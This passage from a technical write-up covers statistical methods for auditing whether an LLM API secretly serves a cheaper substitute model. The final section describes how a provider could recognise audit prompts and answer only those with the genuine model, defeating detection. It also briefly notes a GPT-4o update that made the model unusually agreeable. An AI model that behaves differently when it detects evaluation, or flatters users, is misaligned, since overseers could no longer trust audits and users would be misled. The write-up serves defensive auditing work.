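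The required sample size does not depend on the number of legitimate distributions on the list. An auditor who runs twelve monthly tests must divide the permitted false-alarm rate among them because any one test can raise the alarm. Here the auditor flags the service only if every comparison rejects, so each comparison can use the full rate. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. With Agrawal's bound, the running example of five categories and a radius of 0.05 nats needs 270 draws whether the list has one entry or a hundred.

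This is Csiszár's test of a composite hypothesis, one that allows more than one distribution. When the list has only one entry, it reduces to Hoeffding's test, in the form given in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2021). Csiszár points out that it is also a likelihood ratio test, because n times the smallest divergence is the log of the ratio of the sample's probability under its own frequencies to its probability under the best-fitting authorized distribution. His optimality result for a single KL ball extends to the whole list if the false-alarm probability must shrink at rate ε for every distribution on it.

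The list does affect misses, because a substitute goes undetected if its sample's type falls in any of the balls. Each ball is convex, so the miss rate is at most the sum of the L terms e^(−ne_j), where e_j is the miss exponent for the ball around R_j. In large samples, the ball with the smallest exponent accounts for nearly all the misses.

In the example with configurations at 2% and 6%, the substitute again complies 4% of the time. With only the 2% reference, the two-outcome bounds guarantee error rates of at most 1% at about 3,000 draws. Adding the 6% configuration raises this to about 5,000 draws, because 6% is closer to 4% in KL divergence than 2% is. A test that used the wide ball instead would never detect this substitute.

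The rule also works for continuous monitoring. The auditor keeps a separate bet against each configuration and flags the endpoint only when the wealth in every bet has reached 1/δ. If the service is honest, Ville's inequality implies that the wealth in the bet against the configuration in use ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the probability of a false flag is also at most δ.

### Several kinds of evidence

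An auditor who measures more than one feature must check that a single configuration matches all the results. Suppose the default complies with 2% of harmful requests and writes short replies, while the other configuration complies with 6% and writes long ones. A substitute that complies with 2% and writes long replies matches the default on compliance and the other configuration on length. It would pass if the auditor tested each feature separately against both configurations, although neither configuration has that combination.

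*CertClaim* avoids this by first combining the evidence within each configuration. The researchers used the agent's behaviour on coding tasks and direct questions to the model, and flagged a service only if, for each configuration, at least one kind of evidence ruled it out. This requires a correction for the number of kinds of evidence, but not for the number of configurations. When the 4-bit Qwen model ran in an authorized configuration, this method detected it every time, while choosing the best configuration separately for each kind of evidence detected it 66.7% of the time. For a 6-bit version of Devstral, the rates were 100% and 33.3%.

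Combining evidence was necessary because no single existing test worked for every model, even with a full list of references. With that list, Model Equality Testing separated all the substitutes for the five closed models from honest services, but it did worse than chance on the Qwen model with refusals removed. The full method detected the substitute in every audit except in two Devstral settings, where it detected 80%. Most of the substitutes it missed blended the claimed weights with those of the previous version.

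Two details weaken these results somewhat. The researchers settled on the rule for admitting existing tests as evidence after examining the false alarms from an earlier version of their method. They also accessed the closed models through a commercial gateway and could not check its labels against the developers' records.

### A complete list

The guarantee covers only the configurations on the list. If an honest provider uses one that the auditor left out, the budget paradox returns. *CertClaim* recorded some harmless changes outside its lists, such as a temperature of 1.3, but excluded them from all its performance figures, so the 18 valid settings don't show how the test performs when a list is incomplete.

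Settings such as temperature can take any value in a range. Csiszár's theorem allows an infinite set of references, so an auditor who can calculate the output distribution at each temperature can minimize the divergence over the permitted range. An auditor who has to sample each configuration needs a finite grid. *CertClaim* bounds the effect of the gaps by combining Pinsker's inequality with a bound on how fast the distribution changes with temperature. More draws require a finer grid. For 270 one-token draws at temperatures around 1, with token scores whose variance is at most 1, every permitted temperature must be within about 0.0012 of a grid point for the gaps to add at most one percentage point to the false-alarm bound.

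A provider may also switch between authorized configurations during an audit. If some requests go to the 2% configuration and others to the 6% one, the average rate may be 4%, which the two-entry list would flag. The auditor can avoid this false alarm by adding every mixture of the authorized distributions to the list. If the provider's choice of configuration does not depend on earlier replies, the draws are independent given the sequence of configurations, and their average distribution is one of these mixtures. The earlier bound for non-identical draws then applies, even if the provider keeps each session on one configuration.

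With two outcomes, this makes every rate from 2% to 6% acceptable, including the substitute's 4%. With five categories the loss is usually smaller, because the mixtures of two configurations form only a line segment in a four-dimensional space.

A longer list of legitimate configurations can never make a substitute easier to detect at a given false-alarm rate. For the 4% substitute and 1% errors, applying the earlier data-processing argument to the 6% configuration shows that any valid test needs at least 1,128 draws. A provider could therefore gain by declaring many configurations, particularly ones that behave like a cheaper model. The auditor should require a justification for each entry and agree on the list before the audit.

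### References estimated from samples

The auditor usually has only a calibration sample from each configuration. The auditor can then run a two-sample test of the endpoint against each configuration and flag the endpoint only if every test finds a difference. The same false-alarm argument applies. With the two-sample version of Agrawal's bound, the running case needs 398 draws from the endpoint and 398 from each configuration, or 3,582 calibration draws for a list of nine.

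The calibration frequencies are estimates, and treating them as exact can cause false alarms. If the true rate of compliant replies is 2%, a calibration sample of 1,000 replies will contain 14 or fewer compliant ones about 10% of the time. An auditor who then treated 1.4% as the true rate would flag an honest endpoint more than half the time in audits of more than about 4,600 draws.

*CertClaim* compares the audit with each calibration sample by shuffling the audit and calibration labels within each task type. This controls false alarms at any sample size, provided the calibration and audit data are exchangeable when the service is honest. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so an auditor who reuses one unlucky sample for a hundred audits could raise false alarms in many of them.

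Small differences in how replies are generated can break exchangeability. For one test, the researchers generated many local replies per request in parallel, while the audit asked for one reply per request. At a temperature of 0.15 and with 1,600 prompts, this difference alone invalidated the test. Generating the local replies one at a time fixed the problem.

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* has a smaller flaw of this kind. With 100 local replies and no ties, an honest reply has one of 101 equally likely ranks, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which is not quite a uniform distribution over that interval. The difference hardly matters with 100 prompts, but adding prompts does not shrink it. *CertClaim* uses a slightly different formula that makes the rank exactly uniform.

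### Drift between reference and audit

A reference can also go out of date. If the default compliance rate drifts from 2% to 2.5% after calibration, the false-alarm rate of the test with 779 draws and a threshold of 26 rises from just under 1% to about 9%.

The service behind a model name can change while the name stays the same. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) repeatedly sent a fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months. Each reply included a code that, according to OpenAI, identifies the configuration behind it. Across 69,600 replies, each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code appeared in more than 18.8% of a name's replies. Four of the six names referred to dated versions, which users tend to regard as fixed. The codes show that something in the service varied, but not that the output distribution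 did, and OpenAI does not document exactly what they mean.

Ristea and Mavroudis stress that such changes are often routine maintenance. Such changes can still be large. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so references collected in those four days would have been misleading afterwards.

Evidence from outputs suggests that noticeable changes are less frequent than changes in the codes. In their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per 20 endpoints each month, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. One provider, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly. The monitoring did not count small shifts, so the true number may be higher.

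As with the resellers, collecting the reference and audit replies at the same time largely removes the problem. When that is too expensive, the auditor can first use the border inputs of Chauvin and colleagues to check whether the reference endpoint has changed. An auditor testing whether the model has changed since last month cannot refresh the reference, so a flag may reflect an authorized change as easily as a substitution.

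### Partial substitution

A dishonest provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If each request has a 10% chance of going to the model that complies 5% of the time, the overall compliance rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5% = 2.3%. The divergence from the reference is then 0.00022 nats, about 74 times smaller than the 0.0163 nats for full substitution. Keeping both error rates at 1% takes roughly 50,000 draws instead of 779. For small shares, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the share, so halving the share would require about four times as many draws.

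Partial substitution is hard to tell from honest variation at this level. If the list includes a configuration with a 2.3% compliance rate, or allows mixtures of 2% and 3%, an auditor can't detect the substitution from compliance alone, no matter how many draws they take.

Better prompts can help a great deal. Suppose 10% of requests go to the substitute, and it always gives some reply that the reference never gives. Then 44 requests have a 99% chance of producing that reply at least once. No test can do much better, because the substitute answers none of N requests with probability 0.9^N. By a bound in *CertClaim*, errors of 1% therefore require at least 38 requests, however different the models are.

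*CertClaim*'s experiments used audits of one or four batches. When half the traffic went to a substitute, one-batch audits detected 88.3% to 100% of the services, depending on the claimed model, and four-batch audits detected all of them. The hardest case was a service that sent 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's calls to GPT-5.4 Mini, which audits of either size detected half the time.

These calculations assume that the provider cannot recognize the audit and answer it with the genuine model. When *CertClaim* simulated this for half of its direct questions, detection of the 4-bit Qwen model fell from 100% to 15%. After seeing ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier recognized at least 99.6% of coding tasks written for an audit, while misclassifying 1% of ordinary requests. When the audit used real bug reports from the same software projects as the ordinary requests, the classifier recognized at most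 1.1%, no better than guessing.
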